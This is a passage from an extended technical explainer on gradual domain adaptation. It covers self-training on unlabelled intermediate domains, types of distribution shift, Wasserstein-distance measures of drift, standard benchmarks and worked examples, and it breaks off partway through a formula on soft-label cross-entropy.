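# Gradual domain adaptation: using intermediate domains to keep a model accurate as its inputs drift

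## Why models fail under drift, and what intermediate domains offer

Gradual domain adaptation, also called continuous domain adaptation, is a family of machine-learning methods for keeping a classifier accurate without new labels as its inputs slowly change. A developer trains a model on labelled examples, then adapts it to a series of unlabelled datasets in turn, each slightly further from the training data than the last. Many applications need this because sensors age, road conditions change, and the neural signals that a brain-machine interface reads shift within a single day. Labelling a large new sample after each change would repair the model, but few projects can afford to do it repeatedly.

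Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, trained a small neural network to tell female from male students in American high-school yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 1935. The network was about 98% accurate on other portraits from those years, but about 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so the network lost roughly half of its advantage over chance.

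The photographs come from *A Century of Portraits* (Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues, 2015), which collected 37,921 frontal portraits from 115 schools in 26 states and measured some of how the portraits changed. Smiles grew rapidly wider between the 1900s and the 1950s. The finger waves of the 1930s gave way to the bubble cuts and "winged" flips of the 1960s. The students photographed also changed. Fewer than one in ten American 18-year-olds graduated from high school in the early 1900s, but almost half did by the end of the 1960s, and the schools left out most African Americans, especially in the South, until the middle of the century. How much each of these changes contributed to the lost accuracy is unknown.

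### The terms

A *domain* is a probability distribution over inputs and labels, such as portraits from one period together with the correct answer for each. The model first trains on labelled data from the *source domain*. It must then work on the *target domain*, where the developer has only unlabelled inputs, such as faces from 1969 to 1973. An *intermediate domain* lies between the two and is also unlabelled.

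A model can be trained on unlabelled inputs by using its own predictions as labels. These predicted labels are called *pseudo-labels*, and retraining the model on them is called *self-training*. *Direct adaptation* takes the model from source to target in one step. When Kumar and colleagues self-trained a model directly on the 1969–1973 portraits, its accuracy rose only from 75% to 77%. A quarter of the initial pseudo-labels were wrong, and retraining on them mostly reproduced the mistakes.

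### Three kinds of change

Each input $x$ has a label $y$. A domain can change in its inputs, in its class proportions, or in the rule that links $x$ to $y$, and these changes have different remedies.

*Covariate shift* changes the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, but not the rule that relates inputs to labels, $P(y \mid x)$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but what counts as a pedestrian does not change.

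Under *label shift*, the class proportions, $P(y)$, change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(x \mid y)$, stays fixed. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of a prevention campaign, after which fewer people become infected but those who do have the same clinical picture as before.

*Concept shift* changes the rule $P(y \mid x)$ itself. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its section "Environment and Distribution Shift", gives the example of soft drink names in the United States, where the same drink gets a different label depending on where the speaker lives.

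Real drift rarely involves only one kind of shift. In the yearbook portraits, the faces change over the years, and Kumar and colleagues found that the proportion of women changes too, which adds label shift. Concept shift is a problem for any method without target labels. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme example of all cats becoming "dogs" overnight and all dogs "cats", with no change in the pictures. No algorithm can detect this from unlabelled pictures. Gradual adaptation can follow a changing rule only where the change shows in the inputs, for instance where each class moves visibly and the boundary between the classes moves with it.

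### Why the standard remedies need overlap

Researchers had two well-developed answers to covariate shift before the gradual approach. One is to reweight the source examples. If snowy scenes make up 10% of the training images and 40% of the images in use, each snowy training image should count four times. In general an example at $x$ gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_0(x)},$$

where $p_0$ is the density of source inputs and $p_T$ that of target inputs. The ratio is usually unknown, but a developer can estimate it by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and reading the ratio off its odds. No target labels are necessary.

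The method depends on the source having some examples wherever the target does. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) states this condition as $p_0(x) \geq \epsilon > 0$ at every $x$ that occurs in the target. When the largest such $\epsilon$ is tiny, a few examples get very large weights and the estimate becomes erratic. When no such $\epsilon$ exists, the formula gives an infinite weight at points where there are no training examples. If the two domains do not overlap at all, every training example gets weight zero.

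This is the normal situation with high-dimensional inputs such as images. Even where two domains overlap, the density ratio often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Kumar and colleagues point out. If each of a hundred independent features is 1.1 times as likely under the target, the ratio is about 13,800. The yearbook domains seem to overlap very little. Ginosar and colleagues trained a network to date portraits of female students taken between 1928 and 2010, and its median error on yearbook photographs was four years. A network that accurate would seldom confuse 1930 with 1970, so few portraits from the 1930s could stand in for those of the 1970s in a weighting scheme.

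The other remedy is to align the domains. A network turns each input into a vector in a *feature space* (the vectors that one of its inner layers computes), and training pushes the source and target vectors to have the same distribution. A classifier that works on the source vectors should then, one hopes, work on the target vectors. The justification is a bound by Ben-David and colleagues on the target error of any classifier $h$:

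$$\mathrm{err}_T(h) \leq \mathrm{err}_0(h) + d(P_0, P_T) + \lambda.$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_0$ is the source error. The second term, a discrepancy, is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total error any single classifier can achieve on the two domains together. Alignment reduces the first two terms. The third depends on target labels, so nobody can observe it, and alignment may increase it.

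Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show this with a one-dimensional example. Source inputs are uniform on $[-1, 0]$, with class 1 to the right of $-1/2$. Target inputs are uniform on $[1, 2]$, with class 1 to the left of $3/2$. The rule "class 1 between $-1/2$ and $3/2$" is correct on both domains, so $\lambda = 0$. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input aligns the domains perfectly, since both are then uniform on $[0, 1]$. But class 1 is now in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target, so at every point any classifier is wrong on exactly one of the domains. Source error and target error therefore always sum to 1, and lowering the source error raises the target error by the same amount.

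Sending each target input $x$ to $2 - x$ instead would have worked, because it also covers $[0, 1]$ evenly and maps class 1 onto class 1. But nothing in the unlabelled target data favours this mirrored map over the shifted one. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes the same difficulty in practical high-dimensional problems, where many transformations align the inputs without aligning the classes, and choosing among them takes knowledge of the application.

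### What a dataset in between adds

An example from Johansson and colleagues illustrates this ambiguity. In a square divided into four quadrants, source points fill the upper left and lower right, and target points fill the upper right and lower left. The true label is 1 in the upper half. A model that keeps only the vertical coordinate is right on both domains. A model that keeps only the horizontal coordinate can use the rule "left means 1", which is right on every source point and wrong on every target point. Both models fit the source labels and align the two domains perfectly, so no algorithm could tell from the available data which one is right without a further assumption.

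Now suppose that the classes moved continuously and that someone collected unlabelled points halfway through. The class-1 block, which began at the upper left, slid either right along the top of the square or down along the left side. If the halfway sample shows blocks at the top centre and bottom centre, class 1 slid right. If it shows blocks at the left and right centres, class 1 slid down. The sample therefore shows which class each target block belongs to, even though it has no labels.

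Gradual domain adaptation generalises this. It uses a chain of domains $P_0, P_1, \dots, P_T$, with labelled examples from the source $P_0$ and $n$ unlabelled examples from each later domain up to the target $P_T$. Consecutive domains must be close under some measure of distance, but the source and target may be far apart. He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, call the strategy of breaking one large shift into small ones and dealing with each in turn divide-and-conquer. The simplest version is gradual self-training, in which the model pseudo-labels the first intermediate dataset, retrains on it, labels the next and so on. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) still sets up the problem as a chain of domains and assumes that the divergence between neighbours is small. As *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026)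 notes, the intermediate domains in the standard setting are *given*, meaning observed. Where observations are sparse, an algorithm can *generate* them.

Each small step can introduce some error, and the next step trains on pseudo-labels that already contain it, so more steps could make the model worse. Kumar and colleagues begin their analysis from this worry. On the yearbooks, the gradual route reached 84% accuracy against 77% for the direct one, but one favourable dataset does not show that this holds in general. According to He and colleagues, a longer chain accumulates more pseudo-label error but also gives the model more unlabelled data to learn from, about $nT$ examples in all.

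Some chains of small steps also lack the needed information. In the line example of Zhao and colleagues, if the inputs slide steadily from $[-1, 0]$ to $[1, 2]$ under the fixed rule, they all belong to class 1 halfway along. Class 0 reappears beyond $3/2$, but the inputs are spread as evenly across that boundary as everywhere else, so a model that has followed the slide keeps predicting class 1 and ends up wrong on half of the target. In the square, by contrast, each class kept its share of the data and moved as a recognisable block.

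The absence of labels also separates this setting from *online learning*. In online learning, as Dive into Deep Learning describes it, a model might predict tomorrow's stock price and receive the true price the next day, so it can learn from every mistake. Much work on drifting data streams likewise assumes that some labels keep coming. In *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2026) use full retraining on newly labelled samples as their baseline. Their own method replaces only the outdated examples in a small memory, so it needs far fewer labels, but it still needs some. A gradually adapted model gets no labels after the source domain, so it can become less accurate without any signal of error. Test-time adaptation, which updates a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives, carries the same risk.

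### Four benchmarks

Most experiments in the field use one or more of the same four datasets. The splits below come from Kumar and colleagues for Portraits and the 60-degree version of Rotated MNIST, and from He and colleagues for the rest.

| Benchmark | Task | Source | Intermediate data | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST, 60° | Recognise a digit | 5,000 training and 1,000 validation images at 0–5° | 42,000 images, angle rising from 5° to 60° | 2,000 images at 55–60° |
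| Rotated MNIST, 45° | Recognise a digit | 50,000 upright images | Evenly spaced between source and target | The same 50,000 images at 45° |
| Color-Shift MNIST | Recognise a digit | 50,000 images, pixel values 0 to 1 | Evenly spaced between source and target | The same 50,000 images, pixel values 1 to 2 |
| Portraits | Classify gender | 2,000 images, 1905–1935 | 14,000 images, 1935–1969 | 2,000 images, 1969–1973 |
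| Cover Type | Predict the type of forest cover | 50,000 records nearest to water | 10 domains of 40,000 records | 50,000 records furthest from water |

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the two rotated versions differ in more than the angle. In the 60-degree version, each image appears at only one angle, so a model cannot track a particular "7" across angles. In the 45-degree version, the target consists of rotated source images, so the model is never tested on unfamiliar handwriting. Accuracies on the two versions are not comparable, and the angle still varies between papers. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), for example, uses 60 degrees. In its experiments with a single intermediate domain, accuracy was highest when that domain was near 30 degrees, the midpoint. Accuracy was slightly lower at other positions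 and lowest with no intermediate domain.

Color-Shift MNIST is the most artificial of the four. Adding 1 to every pixel value leaves almost no overlap between source and target, but anyone who knew about the shift could undo it by subtracting 1.

Portraits is the yearbook data reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, usually with seven intermediate domains of 2,000 images each. Ginosar and colleagues sorted the photographs by gender with an automatic classifier and sent the difficult cases to crowd workers, so the "true" labels are themselves judgements based on appearance. He and colleagues describe their target as the last 2,000 images, but they also say they follow the earlier split, which uses the 2,000 images after the intermediate domains as the target and holds the later decades in reserve.

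Cover Type is a tabular dataset with 54 features for each location. Its records are sorted by distance from water, so the drift is across terrain rather than over time.

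## Measuring the shift with Wasserstein distances

Whether a chain of domains counts as gradual depends on how one measures the distance between them. Most theory in the field uses Wasserstein distances, which depend on how far the data would have to move to turn one domain into another. Measures of overlap work badly here because they put any two domains without common points at the maximum distance, whether the inputs moved a little or a lot.

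### Transport plans

In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked how to rearrange one distribution of mass into another with the least average movement. He looked for a map, which sends all the mass at a point to a single destination. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich replaced the map with a *transport plan*, which lists how much mass goes from $x$ to $y$ for every pair of points. Mass at one point can then split between several destinations. As Santambrogio (2010) explains in *Introduction to Optimal Transport Theory*, a plan always exists, even when no map does, such as when a single point mass must be split into two.

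For two finite datasets, a plan is a table $\gamma$. The entry $\gamma_{ij}$ is the mass that moves from source point $x_i$ to target point $y_j$. Each row adds up to the mass at its source point, and each column to the mass at its target point. The $p$-Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(P, Q) = \Big( \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, d(x_i, y_j)^p \Big)^{1/p}.$$

$W_1$ is the average distance the mass travels. $W_2$ is the root mean square of that distance, which gives long moves more weight. $W_\infty$ is the longest single move, under the plan that keeps the longest move as short as possible. For any pair of domains, $W_1 \leq W_2 \leq W_\infty$.

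Suppose half of the source mass is at 0 and half at 0.5, while half of the target mass is at 0.5 and half at 1. One plan shifts all the mass right by 0.5. Another leaves the mass at 0.5 in place and moves the mass at 0 to 1. The average move is 0.5 in both plans, so they tie under $W_1$. $W_2$ uses the root-mean-square move, which is 0.5 for the first plan and about 0.71 for the second, and $W_\infty$ uses the largest move, which is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second. If the two source points are two classes that have both drifted right, only the first plan matches each class with itself.

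### Path length and geodesics

The *path length* of a chain is the sum of the distances between consecutive domains. By the triangle inequality, it is at least the direct distance from source to target. A chain whose path length equals the direct distance lies on a *Wasserstein geodesic*, a shortest path between the two distributions.

One way to build a geodesic between two distributions is to find an optimal transport plan and move each piece of mass along a straight line at constant speed. A fraction $s$ of the way along, the mass $\gamma_{ij}$ moving from $x_i$ to $y_j$ is at the point $(1-s)x_i + s y_j$. *Private Wasserstein Distance* (2024) gives this formula for finite datasets and notes that the distances from any such intermediate distribution to the two ends add up to the distance between the ends.

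A short path needs intermediate domains that lie between source and target and are visited in the right order. Point masses at 0.25 and 0.75 both lie between a source at 0 and a target at 1, but a chain that visits 0.75 first has length 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 2. *Geometrical Insights for Implicit Generative Modeling* (2017) proves more generally that a path is a shortest one only if the distances add up for every ordered pair of points on it.

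### Sliding and fading

Another natural way to get from one distribution to another is to gradually remove mass from the source and add it at the target, rather than moving it. Each intermediate distribution is then a mixture of the two, in changing proportions. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) points out that such a mixture differs from the interpolation obtained by moving the mass.

A point mass can go from 0 to 1 in 20 equal steps by sliding or by fading out at 0 and in at 1. If it slides, it moves 0.05 at each step, so $W_p$ between consecutive steps is 0.05 for every $p$. If it fades, each step takes 5% of the total mass from 0 and puts it at 1. The optimal transport plan moves that 5% a distance of 1, so $W_p$ equals $0.05^{1/p}$.

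| Distance | Sliding, each step | Sliding, whole path | Fading, each step | Fading, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_1$ | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| $W_2$ | 0.05 | 1 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| $W_\infty$ | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Total variation | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 1 |

Total variation, in the last row, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It depends only on how much the two distributions overlap, so it ranks the two paths in the opposite order from $W_2$ and $W_\infty$.

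Smaller steps do not shorten the fading path. Its length over $T$ steps is $T^{1-1/p}$, so 100 steps give a length of 10 under $W_2$ and 100 under $W_\infty$. The sliding path has length 1 for any number of steps.

The tie under $W_1$ is not peculiar to point masses. *Characterization of Gromov-type geodesics* (2021) proves that fading is a shortest path under $W_1$ between any two distributions with a finite average distance. The proof leaves in place the mass that two mixtures have in common and moves only the remainder. Another route to the same result goes through an equivalent formula for $W_1$, its *dual form*:

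$$W_1(P, Q) = \max_{f} \big( \mathbb{E}_P[f] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f] \big),$$

where $f$ ranges over all functions whose slope is at most 1. Replacing 5% of $P$ with $Q$ changes the average of every such function by 5% of the full gap, so it covers exactly 5% of the $W_1$ distance.

He et al. state that, for every $p \geq 1$, path length is smallest if and only if the intermediate domains lie in order along the geodesic, which they define by the sliding construction. This result guides much later work, but the "only if" part fails for $p = 1$, because a fading chain is just as short. The advice to keep the path short therefore favours sliding over fading only when $p > 1$.

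### The mixed-digits experiment

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the difference matters in practice. They kept the source and target of the 60-degree Rotated MNIST benchmark and replaced the intermediate images. In the $i$-th of 20 domains, a fraction $i/20$ of the images came from the 55–60 degree range and the rest from the 0–5 degree range, so no image had an angle in between.

Gradual self-training on this chain reached 33.5% accuracy on the target (±1.5 points over five runs), compared with 33.0% (±2.2) for self-training directly on the target. With intermediate images that actually rotated step by step, gradual self-training had reached 87.9%.

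Adaptation fails here because the model's pseudo-labels for the rotated images start out mostly wrong. The source model was right on only about 32% of the target images, and every rotated image in the mixed domains is just as far from the source as the target images are. The model can already handle the unrotated images in the same domains, but they carry little information about the rotated ones.

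Consecutive mixed domains differ by only 0.05 in total variation, so a developer who used that measure would conclude that the chain is very gradual. $W_1$ is no better a guide, because mixing is a shortest path under $W_1$. No chain between these two domains, including the rotating chain that worked, can have a smaller $W_1$ path length. The rotating chain is probably longer when measured on pixels, since an image that turns through 55 degrees follows a curve in pixel space.

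### Average moves and longest moves

Kumar and colleagues use $W_\infty$ in their theory because it relates to the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest data. If a classifier separates the classes with margin $m$ and every point moves less than $m$, every point stays on the correct side, so the old classifier labels the new domain perfectly.

The other distances give weaker guarantees of the same type. By Markov's inequality, the share of the mass that moves at least $m$ under the optimal plan is at most $(W_p/m)^p$. With a margin of 0.1 and a distance of 0.05, up to half of the data could cross the boundary if the distance is $W_1$, up to a quarter if it is $W_2$, and none if it is $W_\infty$.

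The stronger guarantee is sensitive to outliers. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2022) notes that a few outlying points can make $W_\infty$ very large between domains that look alike, while $W_1$ and $W_2$ stay small. Suppose one point in 10,000 moves to a position 10 units from all the others, which stay fixed. Then $W_1$ is about 0.001 and $W_2$ about 0.1, but $W_\infty$ is about 10. A theorem that requires $W_\infty$ to be smaller than the margin would not apply, even though the change affects one prediction in 10,000.

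$W_2$ is a reasonable compromise, since it penalises fading without letting one point dominate, but papers differ in their choice of $p$. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* does not fix $p$ and measures the total shift by summing $W_p$ along the chain. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* defines both $W_1$ and $W_2$ on features.

### From distance to loss

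A distance is useful here only if it limits how much worse a model can get. Wang and colleagues proved such a limit for any two domains $P$ and $Q$ and any fixed classifier $h$:

$$|L_P(h) - L_Q(h)| \leq K\sqrt{R^2 + 1}\; W_p(P, Q).$$

$L_P(h)$ is the average loss of $h$ on $P$. The constant $R$ bounds how steeply the classifier's output can change as the input moves, and $K$ bounds how steeply the loss can change with the output or the label. The Wasserstein distance here is between joint distributions of inputs and labels. For each labelled example moved, it counts the distance between the old and new inputs plus the distance between the old and new labels, with the two classes coded as −1 and 1.

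The proof first bounds the change in loss for a single example. If the transport plan moves the example's input by $a$ and its label by $b$, the classifier's output changes by at most $Ra$, and the loss by at most $K(Ra + b)$, which is no more than $K\sqrt{R^2+1}\,(a+b)$. Averaging over the optimal plan gives the result for $W_1$, and since $W_1 \leq W_p$, it also holds for every larger $p$.

For example, suppose the loss is the *ramp loss*, which is 1 for a wrong answer and falls to 0 as the output on the correct side grows from 0 to 1. Then $K = 1$, and the average loss is never below the error rate. With $R = 2$ and a distance of 0.05 between the domains, the loss can change by at most $\sqrt{5} \times 0.05 \approx 0.11$. A model with a loss of 0.10 on one domain is therefore wrong on at most about 21% of the next.

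With a steeper classifier, $R = 10$, the same distance allows a change of 0.50. If source and target are a full unit apart, the limit for $R = 2$ is 2.24, which is useless because the loss can never exceed 1. The lemma is therefore informative only for small steps and fairly smooth classifiers. Bounds for whole chains apply it to each step and add up the results.

The lemma is tightest for $W_1$, even though $W_1$ does not separate sliding from fading. This is consistent because the lemma compares the same model on two domains and does not involve retraining. When a fading step replaces 5% of the data, the ramp loss of a fixed model can change by at most 0.05, well within the limit of 0.11. Each step in the mixed-digits chain likewise adds only a little error, but the model cannot correct it before the next step because it has no good pseudo-labels for the new images.

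### Blindness to labels

Unlabelled data show only the distribution of inputs, and the lemma fails if the joint distance is replaced by the distance between input distributions. Suppose half of the data are at 0 and belong to class 1, half are at 1 and belong to class −1, and the two classes then swap places. The input distribution is the same before and after the swap, so every $W_p$ between the old and new inputs is zero. But a classifier that had a ramp loss of 0 before the swap now misclassifies every point and has a ramp loss of 1.

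The joint distance does reflect the swap. Changing the labels in place would shift each example by a distance of 2, while moving each example to its class's new position shifts it by 1. The joint distance is the smaller of the two, which is 1.

Kumar and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the shift class by class. Their distance is the larger of two $W_\infty$ values, one between the old and new inputs of class 1 and the other between those of class −1, so a swap counts as a large shift. The measure ignores class proportions, so they also have to assume that these stay constant. In a separate analysis, where each class is a round Gaussian cloud, they rule out an unnoticed swap by requiring the two centres to stay at least eight times as far apart as either centre moves in one step.

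A developer cannot compute the class-by-class distance or the joint distance, because both require labels from the later domains. He et al. acknowledge this and assume that there is a feature space in which the drift is pure covariate shift, so that all domains share one labelling rule. They argue that the joint distance then reduces to the distance between the features, which needs no labels. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, published in October 2026, still relies on this shared rule.

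A shared rule is not quite enough to make the two distances agree. In the line example of Zhao and colleagues, the rule never changes. If the inputs slide right by 0.1 from $[-1, 0]$, the distance between the old and new inputs is 0.1. But a tenth of the data has crossed the boundary at $-1/2$ into class 1, and changing those labels adds 0.2, so the joint distance is 0.3. The two distances agree only if some optimal transport plan for the features pairs each point with a point of its own class. This is plausible when the classes form separate clusters that move a little at a time, but it fails when the data drift across a fixed boundary, and the distance between features does not reveal the failure.

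### Computing the distance

The optimal plan between two datasets solves a linear program that minimises the total transport cost while keeping the row and column sums of $\gamma$ fixed. In one dimension, it is enough to sort both datasets and match the points in order. For the general case with $n$ points in each dataset, He and colleagues give the running time of an exact solution as about $n^3 \log n$. Going from the 2,000 images in a Portraits domain to the 50,000 in the largest benchmark domains therefore multiplies the running time by about 22,000.

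For datasets of $m$ and $n$ points, some exact optimal plan has at most $m + n - 1$ non-zero entries. For two sets of 50,000 points, that is fewer than 100,000 entries in a table of 2.5 billion.

*Entropic regularisation* is the usual way to save time. It adds a term to the objective that favours spreading the mass over many destinations, which makes the problem easier to solve and reduces the running time to nearly $n^2$. Going from 2,000 to 50,000 points then multiplies the work by about 625. However, the plan is no longer sparse, and its transport cost is higher than the true minimum. Even between two identical datasets, a regularised plan moves some mass. He et al. restore the sparsity by setting the smallest entries to zero.

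*Sliced* distances avoid the large table. A sliced distance is the average of many one-dimensional distances, each computed by projecting both datasets onto a random line and sorting. In high dimensions it is usually much smaller than $W_p$, because a random line is nearly perpendicular to any given shift. If a dataset of 100 features moves by a distance of 1 without changing shape, $W_1$ is 1, but the sliced version is about 0.08. Sliced distances can be useful for comparing the sizes of steps in a chain, but using them in place of $W_p$ in the lemma would make the limit on the loss far too small.

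### Sampling error in high dimensions

Even with faster algorithms, Wasserstein distances are hard to estimate in high dimensions, because a developer has only samples, not the distributions themselves. *Geometrical Insights for Implicit Generative Modeling* reports that in $d > 2$ dimensions, the expected $W_1$ distance between a sample of $n$ points and the distribution it came from shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$. At that rate, halving the error in 10 dimensions takes about 1,000 times as much data. The rate is a worst case, and the error may shrink faster in practice for real images because they occupy only a small part of pixel space.

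The same work gives the example of a uniform distribution on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in a very high-dimensional space. Two random points on this sphere are almost always about $\sqrt{2}$ apart. Unless a sample from this distribution is exponentially large in the dimension, a new point will be more than 1.2 from every point in the sample, so the $W_1$ distance between the sample and the distribution is at least 1.2. A point mass at the centre of the sphere is at $W_1$ distance exactly 1 from the sample, so by this measure it is closer to the sample than the distribution that produced the sample is.

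The measured distance between consecutive domains is therefore above zero even without drift. Two separate samples from this sphere would also be at least 1.2 apart, so a chain of 20 steps in which nothing changed would have an apparent path length of at least 24. A developer can estimate this effect by splitting one domain at random and measuring the distance between the halves. A step in the chain is evidence of drift only to the extent that it exceeds that distance, and the comparison is fair only with equal sample sizes.

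Some distances have much better statistical behaviour, but they give the wrong chains shorter lengths. The *energy distance* compares the average distance between points from different datasets with the average distance within each. The error in its square shrinks like $1/n$ in any dimension. However, *Geometrical Insights for Implicit Generative Modeling* shows that its only shortest paths are mixtures. For the point mass that goes from 0 to 1 in 20 steps, the fading path has an energy length of about 1.4 and the sliding path about 6.3. A developer who minimised this length would choose the kind of chain that failed in the mixed-digits experiment.

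One can also estimate $W_1$ through its dual form, restricting $f$ to a family of functions such as small neural networks. The error then falls to the order of $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, though possibly with a large constant. If the family is too limited, however, it may contain no function that distinguishes two domains, and the estimate will be too low.

### The choice of feature space

Every Wasserstein distance depends on a distance between individual examples, and the obvious choice for images, the difference between pixel values, can be misleading. In Color-Shift MNIST, each of the 784 pixels shifts by 1, which moves every image by $\sqrt{784} = 28$, so the distance between the domains is 28 for every $p$. If a network first subtracts each image's average brightness, the domains become identical and the distance is zero.

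Halfway along a straight line in pixel space from an upright 7 to a tilted 7, the image shows both digits overlaid at half brightness, rather than one 7 at an intermediate angle. A $W_2$ geodesic on raw pixels moves each image along such a line, so it is the wrong kind of path for rotation. When He et al. computed geodesics on raw pixels, the intermediate images were poor approximations of rotated digits. In the feature space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short vectors and reconstructs them, the intermediate points decoded into properly rotated digits. This is why methods that generate intermediate domains usually work on features.

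Distances in different feature spaces are not comparable. Doubling every feature and halving the classifier's slope $R$ doubles the distance but leaves every prediction unchanged, so the product of slope and distance is more informative than the distance alone. A smaller distance is also not always better. In the aligned version of the line example, the feature distance is zero, yet the two domains have opposite labels at every point.

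## Gradual self-training, step by step

Kumar and colleagues gave the first theoretical analysis of gradual self-training in 2020, and *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) still defines the self-training step the same way.

### The algorithm

1. Train a regularised model on the labelled source examples.
2. Take the next unlabelled dataset and let the current model pseudo-label each example.
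3. Drop the 10% of examples on which the model is least confident.
4. Train the model on the remaining examples and their pseudo-labels, again with regularisation.
5. Return to step 2 with the updated model, until no datasets are left.

Confidence here means the highest probability the model assigns to any class. Self-training drops an image classified as a 7 with probability 0.55 before one classified as a 7 with probability 0.95.

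For two classes, coded as −1 and 1, a model with parameters $\theta$ gives each input a score $M_\theta(x)$, and the sign of the score is the predicted class. Leaving out the filter, the update for domain $t$ is

$$\theta_t = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(M_\theta(x_i),\ \mathrm{sign}\,M_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_i)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the unlabelled examples from $P_t$. True labels enter only once, in the training of $\theta_0$. In the formula each model is a fresh minimiser, whereas the published algorithm simply goes on training the same network.

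If the data arrive as one long sequence, the developer has to cut them into windows. Kumar and colleagues used windows of 2,000 images, which gives 21 steps of about 2.6 degrees each on the 60-degree Rotated MNIST. The developer also has to set the number of passes over the data in each round, and can't tune it for target accuracy without target labels. Kumar and colleagues chose it using held-out source images.

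The algorithm labels a whole window before learning from any of it. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* criticises this approach and tries to improve on it.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each input is a single number, with class A spread evenly over [0, 1] and class B over [3, 4]. A simple learner puts its boundary in the middle of the gap between points with different labels. On the source data, the boundary is at 2, with a margin of 1 on each side. Both classes then drift to the right by the same amount at every step.

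| Drift per step | Step | Class A | Class B | Old boundary | Share of A with the wrong pseudo-label | New boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | [0.8, 1.8] | [3.8, 4.8] | 2 | 0% | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 2 | [1.6, 2.6] | [4.6, 5.6] | 2.8 | 0% | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 1 | [1.5, 2.5] | [4.5, 5.5] | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | [3, 4] | [6, 7] | 2 | 100% | none |

With a drift of 0.8, no point crosses the old boundary before the model relabels the data, so every pseudo-label is right. The new boundary lands in the middle of the new gap with its full margin of 1, so the next step starts with the same margin as the first, and the process can continue indefinitely. By the third step, class A fills [2.4, 3.4], and the original source model, with its boundary at 2, would assign all of it to class B. Direct adaptation at that point would start with every point pseudo-labelled B, and retraining cannot recover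 a class that is missing from the labels.

With a drift of 1.5, half of class A is already beyond the boundary at the first step. The learner labels that half B, so points with different labels meet at 2 and the boundary stays there, even though there is an empty gap between 2.5 and 4.5. At the second step every point lies to the right of 2 and gets the label B. The failure comes from the size of each step rather than the total distance, since four steps of 0.8 carry the data further than two steps of 1.5 without causing it.

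Dropping the least confident examples lets this learner tolerate only slightly more drift. If the drift is 1.05, then 5% of class A crosses the boundary at the first step. The filter removes all of those points because they are among the closest to the boundary. If the drift is 1.5, the filter removes the points between 1.9 and 2.1 but leaves wrong labels on everything from 2.1 to 2.5.

The boundary can also turn, as in a two-dimensional example from Kumar and colleagues. Class 1 starts at (1, 1) and class −1 at (−1, −1), and the source model uses only the vertical coordinate. Class 1 then moves down to (1, 1/3) and on to (1, −1/3), while class −1 moves up by the same amounts. The source model labels every point correctly after the first move but incorrectly after the second, so self-training directly on the final data only reinforces its mistakes. After the first move, the classes are close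 together vertically but still far apart horizontally, so a model retrained on this data to have a wide margin must rely mainly on the horizontal coordinate. That model still classifies every point correctly after the second move.

### Why regularisation matters

The flaw in retraining a model on its own labels is that the model already agrees with all of them. The loss may still be above zero, because losses such as the ramp loss also penalise scores that are correct but small. But retraining can remove that penalty without moving the decision boundary.

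In the example above, suppose the source model's score is $x - 2$. After a drift of 0.8, the nearest point of class A is at 1.8 and its score is −0.2, short of the −1 needed for zero ramp loss. Multiplying the whole model by 5 gives the score $5(x - 2)$, which is −1 at that point, below −1 for the rest of class A, and above 1 for all of class B. The loss is now zero, but the boundary is still at 2, so 60% of class A will be on the wrong side at the next step.

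Regularisation rules this out by limiting the slope $R$. If the score can change by at most 1 per unit of input, going from −1 to 1 takes a distance of at least 2. The gap between 1.8 and 3.8 is exactly that wide, so the only model with zero loss is $x - 2.8$, whose boundary is in the middle of the gap.

In ordinary supervised learning, regularisation mainly stops a model from fitting noise in a small sample, so it matters less as the sample grows. In gradual self-training, it is needed to restore the margin after each step. The rescaled model would have zero loss even on infinitely many examples, so more data should not help. Kumar and colleagues tested this prediction.

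### Hard and soft labels

The algorithm uses *hard* labels. If the model gives an image a 70% chance of showing a woman, the pseudo-label is "woman", whereas a *soft* label would keep the 70%. Soft labels preserve the model's uncertainty, but training on them alone doesn't change the model, because its predictions already match them.

Let $p$ be the old model's probability for an example and $q$ the new model's. The usual loss for soft labels is the cross-entropy

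$$-p \log q - (1 - p)\log(1 - q),$$

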